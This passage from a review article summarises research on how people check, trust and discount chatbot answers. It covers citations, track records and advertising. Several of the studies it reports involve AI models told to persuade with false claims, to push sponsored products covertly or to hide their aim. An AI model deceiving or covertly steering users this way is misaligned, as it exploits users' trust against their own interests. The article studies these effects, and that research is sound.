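The experiment also tested only good sources. Kim and colleagues suspect that bad sources could increase overreliance by making an answer look more trustworthy. This may have happened to some of the dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study.

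### Supplied results and people's own searches

Most people in these experiments didn't look at the sources, so the results don't show how much checking could help if everyone did it. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, came closer to testing this. They gave 560 participants nine model-written answers each: three true, three slightly false and three grossly false. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a screenshot of Google's top three results for the question. A third had to run a search, using a prefilled query they could edit, and upload a screenshot of the results.

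| Group | True answers | Slightly false | Grossly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Supplied results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

The ratings run from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Supplied search results and people's own searches lowered ratings of false answers by similar amounts, but only people's own searches raised ratings of true ones. The gap in ratings between true and slightly false answers was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches.

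After searching, people still rated slightly false answers well above the middle of the scale, although about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. Having the evidence on screen wasn't enough, because they still had to notice a small difference between it and the answer they were rating.

Nahar and colleagues suggest that people distrust an AI that supplies evidence for its own claims, which would explain why supplied results didn't raise ratings of true answers. A simpler explanation is that people who searched could open the pages and read more, while the others had only a screenshot. The difference between the two groups on true answers was also small (p = 0.045).

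These search results differ from ordinary citations because the researchers searched for the question, so the results could contradict the answer. A model that searches for support for what it has already written may find only pages consistent with it.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites experiments in which looking up a false news story made people more likely to believe it. In the paper's own experiment, some people always checked a chatbot's answers and others never did, and whether they checked depended more on the person than on the answer.

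### How often people open the links

Outside experiments, people seem to rarely open links in AI answers. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18% of these produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited three or more sources. People clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

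Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was an AI summary, compared with 15% when there wasn't. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% without. The summaries may not have caused these differences, because Google shows them more often for long searches and questions. Someone who asks a simple question may need only a one-sentence answer, whether or not AI wrote it.

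The 1% figure could be slightly too low, because Pew Research Center matched clicks against at most three links per summary and collected the summaries in April, by which time some had probably changed. Even so, the figure is far below the rates in experiments. In a user study of several chatbots, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found the highest rates for ChatGPT, where people hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. People checked even more often in the experiments by Liao and Sundar and by Villavicencio and colleagues, although one uncertainty display reduced checking.

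Experiments probably overstate how often people check answers in everyday life, since participants know that researchers are studying their responses. But a low click rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless, because Pew Research Center's averages combine trivial searches with important ones.

### Checking the summary instead of the claim

People who do check may also check something different when an AI chose the sources. In *When the source is a bot* (2026), Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari watched 30 adults in the summer of 2023 as they researched questions such as whether a friend should buy an expensive detox kit. Each participant used both Google and Bing Chat, a chatbot that cited web pages.

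On Google, all 30 participants consulted at least three sources, and 23 visited official ones such as the health ministry. With Bing Chat, half of them opened its links, mainly to check whether it had summarised the pages correctly, which the researchers call "representation evaluation". A chatbot could pass this check by accurately summarising a page that is wrong, such as one selling detox kits. Someone comparing independent sources might discover the error.

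Twelve participants judged the chatbot by the kind of source it cited, for example by objecting that it relied on news sites instead of scientific ones. That check can catch a poor choice of source, but none of them asked the chatbot why it had chosen its sources. *Who says that's true?*, a short summary of the study, adds that almost nobody asked the chatbot for evidence.

The sample was small, many participants had little experience with chatbots, and an observer was watching them. The study is therefore better evidence that people use these checks than of how common each check is. Researchers who audit citations often overlook the same thing. According to *Verified Misguidance*, the usual methods test whether a source supports the claim, but not whether it was suitable for the question.

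### What users write back

Users can also ask a chatbot for its evidence. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin studied how often they do so, using two public collections of conversations that yielded 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

A language model sorted these replies into three groups. "Checking" meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", and "challenging" meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. If the user carried on without doing either, the reply counted as "accepting". Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

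Answers often appealed to authority without linking to a source. Phrases that invoked research, experts or reports, such as "according to the official notice", appeared in 31.9% of the answers, and explicit web addresses in 1.33%. The program that detected these phrases was right in about two-thirds of the cases that a person reviewed, so the share of answers with such phrases may be nearer 21%. The share with web addresses may be higher than 1.33%, because the collections don't always preserve the links that users saw. Even so, appeals to authority seem to have been far more common than links.

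The 28.7% does not measure how often people verify answers. The records don't show clicks or searches in another window, so a user who quietly looked up a claim and found it correct would count as accepting it. Someone who closed the chat after an answer doesn't appear at all. A challenge may also come from a user who is mistaken.

Conversations also varied widely around the average. In a tenth of the longer ones, users checked or challenged the answer in at least 70% of their replies to checkable answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing, perhaps because people can tell when technical advice has failed, for example when a printer still doesn't work.

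### Contradictions as a warning sign

Asking a model "Are you sure?" can reveal a contradiction, which users can recognise even if they know nothing about the subject. But the reply isn't independent evidence, because it comes from the same model that made the claim.

Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One person wanted to know whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the change, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Others also said such changes made them trust ChatGPT less.

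Asking ChatGPT again rarely helped. When participants repeated their questions with suggested prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose more than twice as often as it fell, and some said it rose because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

In the main experiment, three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% when it didn't. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those three wrong answers may also have been less tempting for other reasons.

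Most people still accepted the contradictory answers, although the researchers thought the contradictions were easy to spot. A reader who notices a contradiction also can't tell from that alone which of the two statements is true. Consistent answers can also be wrong, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. And some models readily change their answers when a user contradicts them, so a changed answer doesn't always mean the original was wrong.

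## How trust changes after observed errors

A user who catches a chatbot contradicting itself, or looks up an answer and finds it wrong, learns something about the chatbot as well as the answer. To benefit later, the user has to rely on the chatbot less on questions where it is likely to fail again. This requires remembering its errors and having some idea which other questions would produce them.

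### Learning whom to believe

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, use two tendencies to explain how people take advice from human advisors. People give their own opinion more weight than an advisor's, which psychologists call egocentric discounting, and they form a view of each advisor's reputation. They form this view quickly, and an advisor can easily lose a good reputation.

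People can sometimes judge how reliable an advisor is even when nobody tells them the right answers. Jones and colleagues describe how Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants guessed the years of historical events, then saw an advisor's guess along with a range of possible years. An advisor who dates the American constitution to 1450 clearly knows little, and a range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the advisor is unsure. A guess close to the true date can also remind people of something they half knew.

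Agreement is another clue. Pescetelli and Yeung found in 2021 that people without feedback came to trust advisors who confidently agreed with them. This works only if people's own answers are usually right. With two options per question and independent errors,

Agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

where p is the person's accuracy and a the advisor's. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, a study from 2024 by Jaquiery and Yeung, participants working alone got 71% of the answers right in a visual task. An advisor who is right 90% of the time would agree with such a person on 67% of questions, and an advisor who guesses would agree on 50%. On questions about historical dates, participants got 59% right, and the same two advisors would differ by only seven points. For someone who is right half the time, they would agree equally often. Agreement is therefore least useful on the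 subjects people know least about.

Researchers came to expect people to judge machines' mistakes too harshly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they would do better to keep using it, a pattern that became known as algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues later described the opposite, a preference for algorithmic over human advice, so the evidence was mixed before chatbots arrived. If algorithm aversion applied to chatbots, a few obvious mistakes should drive users away.

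### Four conversations, with and without the right answers

Jones and colleagues tested this with the design described earlier, in which people discuss five questions with an advisor and then answer them again. In Experiment 1, the first four conversations covered questions the participant had answered most confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. The advisor, GPT-4.5, agreed with the participant in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants learned the right answer after each conversation.

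Participants were very unsure about the fifth question. The advisor always argued against their answer, and was right for about half of the participants in each group. Experiment 2 was the same, except that participants never learned the right answers. The table shows how often participants adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question.

| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | Experiment 1: feedback (123 students) | Experiment 2: no feedback (128 students) |
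|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Never right | 61% | 89% |

With feedback, the advisor's record mattered, although on this measure only the difference between the always-right and never-right advisors was statistically significant. Even the advisor that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61% of people, more than the 40% who would have switched by chance.

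Those participants knew that the advisor had a poor record. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the advisor that had always been right, and rated how often it said wrong things at 5.6, compared with 3.0. Many still followed its advice despite trusting it less. They were very unsure about the question and had little basis for disputing its arguments.

Without feedback, the advisor's record did not affect participants' final answer, even though they had noticed some of its errors. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they sided with it 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also rated the always-wrong advisor as wrong more often (4.0 compared with 3.0). Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer on a particular question, but not sure enough to conclude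 that the advisor was unreliable.

### Giving up an answer they were sure of

Experiment 3 tested, with 420 students, whether people had followed the bad advisor on the fifth question only because they had no idea of the answer themselves. This time, the last question was one that the participant had already answered correctly with great confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned who got feedback. Half of the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" naming an answer.

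| Type of advice | Gave up the right answer, advisor always right before | Gave up the right answer, advisor never right before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Fewer than 3% would have switched by chance. The advisor's record again mattered only with feedback. Without feedback, the advisor that had never been right persuaded 48% of people to abandon an answer they had been almost certain of, and the difference from 38% could easily be due to chance. High confidence combined with four confirmed errors did give people some protection, since persuasion in the two groups that had both was not significantly above chance.

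Conversation persuaded people much more often than hints did (42% compared with 17% overall). When people received feedback, a good record raised the odds of persuasion about eightfold in conversation and fivefold for hints, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may therefore learn that a chatbot is reliable much as they learn that a fuel gauge is, without developing any special rapport through conversation.

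A good record also made people more likely to follow the advisor when it was wrong. Of those who had seen it confirmed right four times, two-thirds then let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had the same conversations without confirmation. Jones and colleagues didn't test this difference statistically, but with about 50 people in each group, a gap of 29 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

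### AI advisors and human ones

Experiment 4 compared AI advisors with human ones. Of 263 American adults recruited online, 140 discussed their questions with GPT-5 and 123 with another participant assigned to persuade them. All of them got feedback, and their advisor had been right either every time or half the time. People felt confident about all the questions, including the last. Participants weren't told whether their advisor was a person or an AI, but 94% of those talking to GPT-5 correctly judged that it was an AI.

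Across all five conversations, participants settled on the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A good record also made a far bigger difference for the AI. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that may be due to chance.

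This may be because the human advisors often couldn't explain the right answer even when the researchers assigned it to them. In 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, they made false statements, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". GPT-5 did so in about 5%. Someone who hears a bad argument for a correct answer may think the advisor was just lucky. People may also expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, and so treat a machine's past performance as a better guide to its future answers. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Its human advisors were also ordinary participants, so it doesn't show how an AI's record would compare with a doctor's or a teacher's.

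The results support one part of algorithm aversion, in that errors reduced the AI's success more than the human advisors'. When the advisor was right only half the time, the AI's success rate fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while the human advisors' fell from 50% to 45%. But the AI started so much higher that, after being wrong half the time, it was still about as persuasive as a human who had never been wrong.

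### Where trust starts

People relied heavily on the advisor from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to distrust it at first and rely on it more as it proved itself. In Experiment 2, reliance showed no systematic change across conversations. In Experiment 1, when participants received feedback, persuasion by the advisor that was never right fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, counting only conversations in which it disagreed with the participant.

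The researchers conclude that people's trust in language models "is lost rather than gained". This is mostly right, but confirmed successes seem to add some trust. In Experiment 1, the advisor that was always right became more persuasive over the first four conversations (from 80% to 95%), and the comparison of people with and without feedback in Experiment 3 also suggests a gain. In Experiment 4, the planned test found no significant rise for an AI with a perfect record (83% to 90%), but it was biased against finding one because most of the claims in the first conversation were true and only half of those in the last were. When the researchers compared conversations with the same mix of true and false claims, the rise was larger (74% to 90%) and just significant. Trust also had little room to grow because it started high.

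Outside the laboratory, people need much longer to build a useful record of a model's accuracy. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and another 80%. The chance of five right answers in a row is 77% with the better model and 33% with the worse one, so a run of five is weak evidence of which model a person is using. A run of 20 is much stronger evidence, because the chances are 36% and 1%. But a user who checks one answer in ten would need 200 answers to check 20, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

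### When the truth is more persuasive

Jones and colleagues generally found that true claims had no persuasive advantage over false ones when listeners could argue with an advisor. An advantage was plausible because false claims are harder to defend, so listeners might expose them by arguing, even without feedback. In the last conversation of Experiment 1, false claims persuaded 82% of people and true ones 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. True claims also had no advantage in the last conversation of Experiment 2.

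The exception is people who are already confident. The researchers pooled 677 conversations from all four experiments in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record couldn't explain the result. Among people who were 50% confident in their answer, the AI was an estimated 1 percentage point more likely to persuade them when its claim was true than when it was false. Among those who were 90% confident, the gap was about 17 points. Nearly all of this increase came from people who started out right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the AI's predicted chance of misleading them fell from 82% to 60%. People who were confidently wrong were almost as easy to correct as those who were unsure.

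This fits the plausibility check, which depends on relevant knowledge. In Experiment 4, true claims also did better than false ones when the advisor was human (65% compared with 33%), but their advantage was smaller and not quite significant when the advisor was an AI (78% compared with 63%). Bare hints gave true claims no advantage, even among confident people, so something in the conversation must reveal the weakness of a false claim. The model conceded in 8% of the conversations in which it had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Confidence still mattered when the researchers excluded the conversations with concessions.

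However, confidence may not be a reliable safeguard. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. The researchers had chosen deceptive questions, but people also tend to consult a chatbot when they aren't sure of the answer.

People who liked effortful thinking more were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points per standard deviation, but people who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability were not. Flattery may have helped the advisor persuade people. The odds of persuasion were about two and a half times as high when its opening message flattered the participant, though the researchers didn't assign flattery at random.

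### How far the experiments reach

The percentages don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in normal use. The researchers instructed both GPT-5 and the now-retired GPT-4.5 to persuade, even with false claims. In normal use, a chatbot rarely has to defend an answer chosen for it in advance, and rarely gets four questions wrong in a row.

The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university. Experiment 4 had an older and broader sample, but everyone in it got feedback, so the finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes only from students. Nobody earned money for right answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment and feedback together made people reject far more wrong answers, so paid participants might have argued back harder. Persuasion rates in Experiments 1 and 2 were also very high partly because the last question was chosen to be one on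 which people were least sure.

Participants had only five conversations, which averaged little more than a minute each in Experiment 1. They also received unusually good feedback, which was immediate, came from an authority, and applied to a single claim. By contrast, someone who follows a chatbot's career advice may wait years for a result, and then can't tell how much of it the advice caused.

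### What an easy mistake suggests

Even with perfect feedback, a user has to judge what an error on one question implies about others. With people, the difficulty of the question is a good guide. Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. The weak student is ten times as likely to fail an easy question (20% compared with 2%) but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% compared with 40%), so a mistake on an easy question is strong evidence of weakness. Similarly, success on a hard question is good evidence of strength (60% compared with 20%), while success on an easy one is only weak evidence (98% compared with 80%).

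This reasoning fails for a source whose errors don't depend on how hard people find a problem. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to GPT-3.5. The model got 82% right and the average person 67%, but the model did worse than people on the problems that people found easy. How hard people found a problem had no measurable relation to whether the model solved it.

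The researchers then paid 911 participants for accurate predictions of the model's performance and 222 for predictions about a randomly chosen person. For each ten-point increase in the percentage of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of performance by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for the model. They apparently suspected that the model differed from people, but still expected it to struggle with problems people find hard. Seeing the model fail an easy problem lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail a hard one, and seeing it solve a hard problem raised them more than seeing it solve an easy one.

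Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection. It can produce too much trust as well as too little, because seeing a model solve a hard problem can lead people to assume it will get easy ones right. GPT-3.5 is very old, and a current model would have little trouble with these problems, but newer models also have uneven abilities. In Fan and colleagues' tests without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated far more about research papers than about code, a gap that few users would guess from its skill at programming.

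### Sixty decisions

Projection might fade as people gain experience. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this over 60 decisions, far more than Jones and colleagues' five conversations. They labelled problems that people find easy as blue and hard ones as green. Humans got 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones right, while the AI got 66% of each. Participants assigned each problem to a human or the AI, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. At the end, they chose who would do ten more problems of each colour.

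Giving the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI works best, with 72% right on average. Using the AI for everything gets 66% right, and using humans for everything gets about 50%. Someone who projects human difficulty onto the AI will find the best plan hard to believe, because they will assume that an AI that beats people on the hard problems is more able and should beat them on the easy ones too.

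When the AI had a name, typed out its answers and appeared in the instructions as an active agent, 55% of the 59 participants chose the best plan and 34% used the AI for everything. When the researchers presented the same AI to 58 others as a "black box", 73% chose the best plan and 15% used the AI for everything. A human-like presentation seems to encourage human-like inferences. But the results could have been similar if participants had simply trusted the black box less overall, because the researchers had chosen success rates that made overuse the more likely mistake. In both groups, a substantial minority hadn't found the best plan after 60 results, although each person saw results only for the option they had picked.

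### Strange errors and sensible ones

People also judge an error by whether a sensible person could have made it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If someone asks Dewey which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misheard the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much odder.

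The researchers collected real exchanges in which Dewey had misunderstood the question. They paired answers that parents had rated as equally useless, but one as more reasonable than the other. They showed one kind to 451 current or expecting parents and the other kind to 454. The less reasonable errors lowered people's opinion of Dewey's performance 80% more than the more reasonable ones did. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable errors, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable ones.

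Both kinds of error came from the same chatbot, and parents rated most of its answers as highly useful, so the strange errors weren't a sign of a worse product. They still drove some people away, as algorithm aversion would predict. The effect on actual use is less certain because only 3.3% of one group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the other (about 6) went on to use Dewey.

Unlike Jones and colleagues' participants, these parents saw only failures, and the answers had obviously missed the point. The two sets of results are compatible if people lose a lot of trust in a chatbot when they notice its errors and hardly any when they don't. A chatbot whose answers miss the point may then lose more trust than one whose answers are relevant but made up.

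### From one question to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answers, using a much wider range of subjects. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different one, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tests, which covered subjects including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

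For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change how people expected it to do on the other. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, didn't affect their expectations about arithmetic. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. A program trained on people's judgements predicted that they would revise their view 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would do little to change what people expected on a difficult chemistry question, while a wrong answer would make them doubt that the model could answer it.

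These inferences can be badly wrong. People who saw Llama 2, a 2023 model, work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a short sum, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues calculated how well people's expectations matched the performance of eight models. GPT-4, the most capable, had the best match if people used a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but the worst if they used it only when at least 99% sure it was right. The researchers conclude that capable models can create false confidence. This is weak evidence about any particular model, because the scores in the strict case were very close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best-scoring model) and relied on the program's estimates of what people would believe.

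*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. This seems to conflict with the many pairs of questions that led nobody to change their mind. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see some subjects, such as mathematics and physics, as sharing an ability, and others, such as mathematics and literature, as separate. If so, how widely people generalise from an error would depend on which subjects a researcher compares.

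### Knowing an advisor's quality without using it

A user who has correctly learned how good an advisor is must still apply that knowledge to each answer. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. Participants watched moving dots for half a second, marked the direction they thought most were moving, and said how confident they were. They then saw an artificial advisor's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the true direction.

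Each of the 89 participants completed 378 rounds over two sessions, 54 with each of seven advisors. One advisor was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was 20 points less accurate. Others differed in their average confidence or in how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and one resembled the participant in every respect. The researchers calculated the best possible final answer in each round from everything the participant knew by then.

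In the first experiment, with 46 participants, advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51%. The most accurate advisor produced the largest gain, 16 points, but people still scored six points lower than they would have by copying it every time. The best possible use of its advice would have gained them another 12 points.

On average, people moved 36% of the way towards the advice, close to the third that is typical with human advisors. If two sources are equally accurate and err independently, the error of a compromise, relative to either source alone, is roughly

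Relative error = √[(1 − w)² + w²]

where w is the weight of advice. Halfway (w = 0.5), this is 0.71, and at 0.36 it is 0.73, so some egocentric discounting costs almost nothing with an equal. With a much better advisor, it costs a great deal. If the advisor's typical error is half the size of the person's, the ideal weight is 0.8 and the relative error 0.45, but someone who gives the advice a weight of 0.45 ends up at 0.59. In the experiment, people relied more on the most accurate advisor than on the others, but on average still gave it less than half the weight.

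Ignorance of that advisor's accuracy doesn't explain this, because participants correctly rated the advisor as more accurate than themselves when asked afterwards. In a second experiment, the researchers told 43 people beforehand their own accuracy and average confidence and those of each advisor. The average weight of advice was 35%, and people's use of advice was not significantly closer to the ideal.

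Zonca and colleagues attribute the loss partly to egocentric discounting and partly to what they call a global-to-local deficit, a difficulty in using general knowledge about an advisor to decide a particular case. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) compares this deficit to admitting that an expert knows more in general, then too often adding "but not in this particular case". People also gave more weight to advisors who were more confident on average, even when those advisors were no more accurate.

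Zonca and colleagues' participants used advice too little, while Jones and colleagues' participants followed bad advice too readily. The form of the advice probably explains much of the difference. Zonca and colleagues' advisors showed only a line on a screen and a confidence rating, much like the bare hints in Experiment 3, which persuaded few people. The advisors couldn't argue for their answers, and participants had just seen the dots for themselves. In both studies, what people knew about the advisor affected their decisions less than it should have. People who rated the always-wrong chatbot as unreliable still followed it, and those who knew that an artificial advisor was better than they were still used its advice too little.

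The third of participants whose use of advice came closest to the ideal gained an average of 13 points in accuracy, while the third furthest from it gained between zero and two points with most advisors. Participants who used advice better also tended to be better judges of their own answers, with confidence that was higher when they were right and less inflated overall. This held after accounting for how accurate people were without advice.

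## Whether people consider an AI's motives and hold it to account

A track record shows how often an advisor has been wrong, but not why. The reason matters because an advisor who doesn't know one subject may still be right about another, while an advisor with something to gain may mislead people where the gain is largest. People guard against such advisors by discounting advice from anyone who profits when it is followed, and by thinking less of anyone who sounded sure of a claim that proves false. Both safeguards depend on the speaker having interests and a reputation, which a chatbot has only indirectly.

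### Discounting advice from people who gain by it

Suppose a credit card has a 50% chance of being the best one for you. An acquaintance would certainly recommend it if it is the best, and would recommend it by mistake one time in five if it isn't. His recommendation then raises the chance to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.2), or 83%. If a large bonus would make him recommend the card regardless, the chance stays at 50%. A close friend offered the same bonus might recommend the card only two times in five when it isn't the best, so her recommendation still raises the chance to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.4), or 71%.

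Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*, turned this reasoning into a model. It assumes that a speaker tries to maximise

Speaker's goal = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely benevolent one. A listener who knows the speaker's gain and has some idea of λ can work out how much a recommendation says about their own gain.

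The researchers asked 626 American adults to judge recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. In the credit-card version, the advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would earn nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. People trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the advisor cared about them. The model's predictions correlated with average ratings at 0.94 or higher in all three scenarios. A simpler rule that subtracted the bonus from the advisor's benevolence did about as well.

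A second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished the model from the crude rule by having the advisor and the participant share the reward, for example by splitting the referral bonus. Larger bonuses now made people trust the advice more, as the model predicted, while the crude rule predicted the opposite. So people were considering whether the advisor's interests conflicted with their own.

These results show what people can do when someone explains the incentives to them. The researchers stated each bonus just before asking for a rating, and in the second experiment they explained the shared reward and excluded 83 people who still didn't understand it. A chatbot user usually has to think about incentives unprompted, and the company that stands to gain isn't visibly part of the conversation.

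### Sponsored recommendations

Companies have begun to sell space beside chatbot answers, and possibly influence over the answers themselves. According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. The paper also describes an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when their instructions gently favoured it.

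*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether shoppers notice when an AI promotes products. In the study, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to one of five leading language models.

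Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books it had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, with anyone who noticed no bias scored as zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
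| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did usually named the right books, so the difficulty was in becoming suspicious at all. Much of the persuasion also contained nothing false to catch, because the models rarely invented facts about books. More often, they added caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and people were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where this happened. People can't easily notice praise that a chatbot has left out, just as they can't easily notice steps missing from AI-written event plans.

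The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with a reduction of about 12 points, but even that would remove only about a third of the effect of telling the chatbot to persuade. The researchers also recruited the labelled group a few weeks later than the unlabelled one, which makes this comparison slightly less reliable than the others. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some people may have read "Sponsored" without regarding the chatbot's advice as biased, so the labelled group's low detection score doesn't mean that people overlooked the labels.

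Participants could exchange their book for $1, and about a third in each group kept the book. When the researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and how, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen labels all along, so they seem to have learned something from the full explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels. Most of those who had kept the book still did, which is reasonable if they expected to enjoy it. Since a sponsored novel is not a wrong answer, this experiment can't show that people made worse choices.

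*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 participants, put personalised advertisements into a chatbot's replies. Even with a disclosure, about half of the participants noticed no advertisements. Without a disclosure, people found the replies with advertisements more credible and helpful than ordinary replies. The disclosure made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and more intrusive, so some people discounted its advice once they knew about the advertising.

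Users who suspect that a sponsor is influencing an AI's recommendations can add a short request to their question to reduce that influence, though this helps only those who think to do it. *Just Ask for a Table* tested such requests, and the most effective one made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer in ten open models.

### When the chatbot's interest is no secret

If people fail to discount sponsored advice because they don't notice the sponsor, disclosing the sponsor should help. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with a choice between two funds that track the same index but charge different fees. Suppose provider A takes $1 from each payment and 5% of the final value, while provider B takes $3 and 2%. Before any change in the index, a $100 payment leaves the saver 99 × 0.95 = $94.05 with A and 97 × 0.98 = $95.06 with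 B. The index multiplies both amounts equally, so B is better for $100 payments whatever the market does, though A is better for $20 payments. The right choice doesn't depend on the saver's taste for risk, but few people would see it at a glance.

A random draw decided which provider the chatbot promoted. The share of people choosing correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher than without advice when the chatbot promoted the better provider, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Another group saw the chatbot presented as their own bank's, with a disclosure that the bank had a financial interest in the choice. This chatbot was just as influential.

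In Oktar and colleagues' model, a bank that profits from the sale should lose credibility unless investors think it shares their interests. Some of these investors may have thought it did, or they may have judged the chatbot's arguments about fees on their merits and found them convincing. Human advisors on commission also swayed people, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The experiment had no human advisor without a commission, so it can't show whether a financial interest would have made investors trust a person's advice any less than it made them trust the bank's.

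People sometimes take a chatbot's commercial motive into account. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites work by Farmer and Harding in which explicit signs of a profit motive lowered what people would pay for products an AI recommended, compared with products a human recommended.

The clearest case is a political experiment in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to hide its aim.

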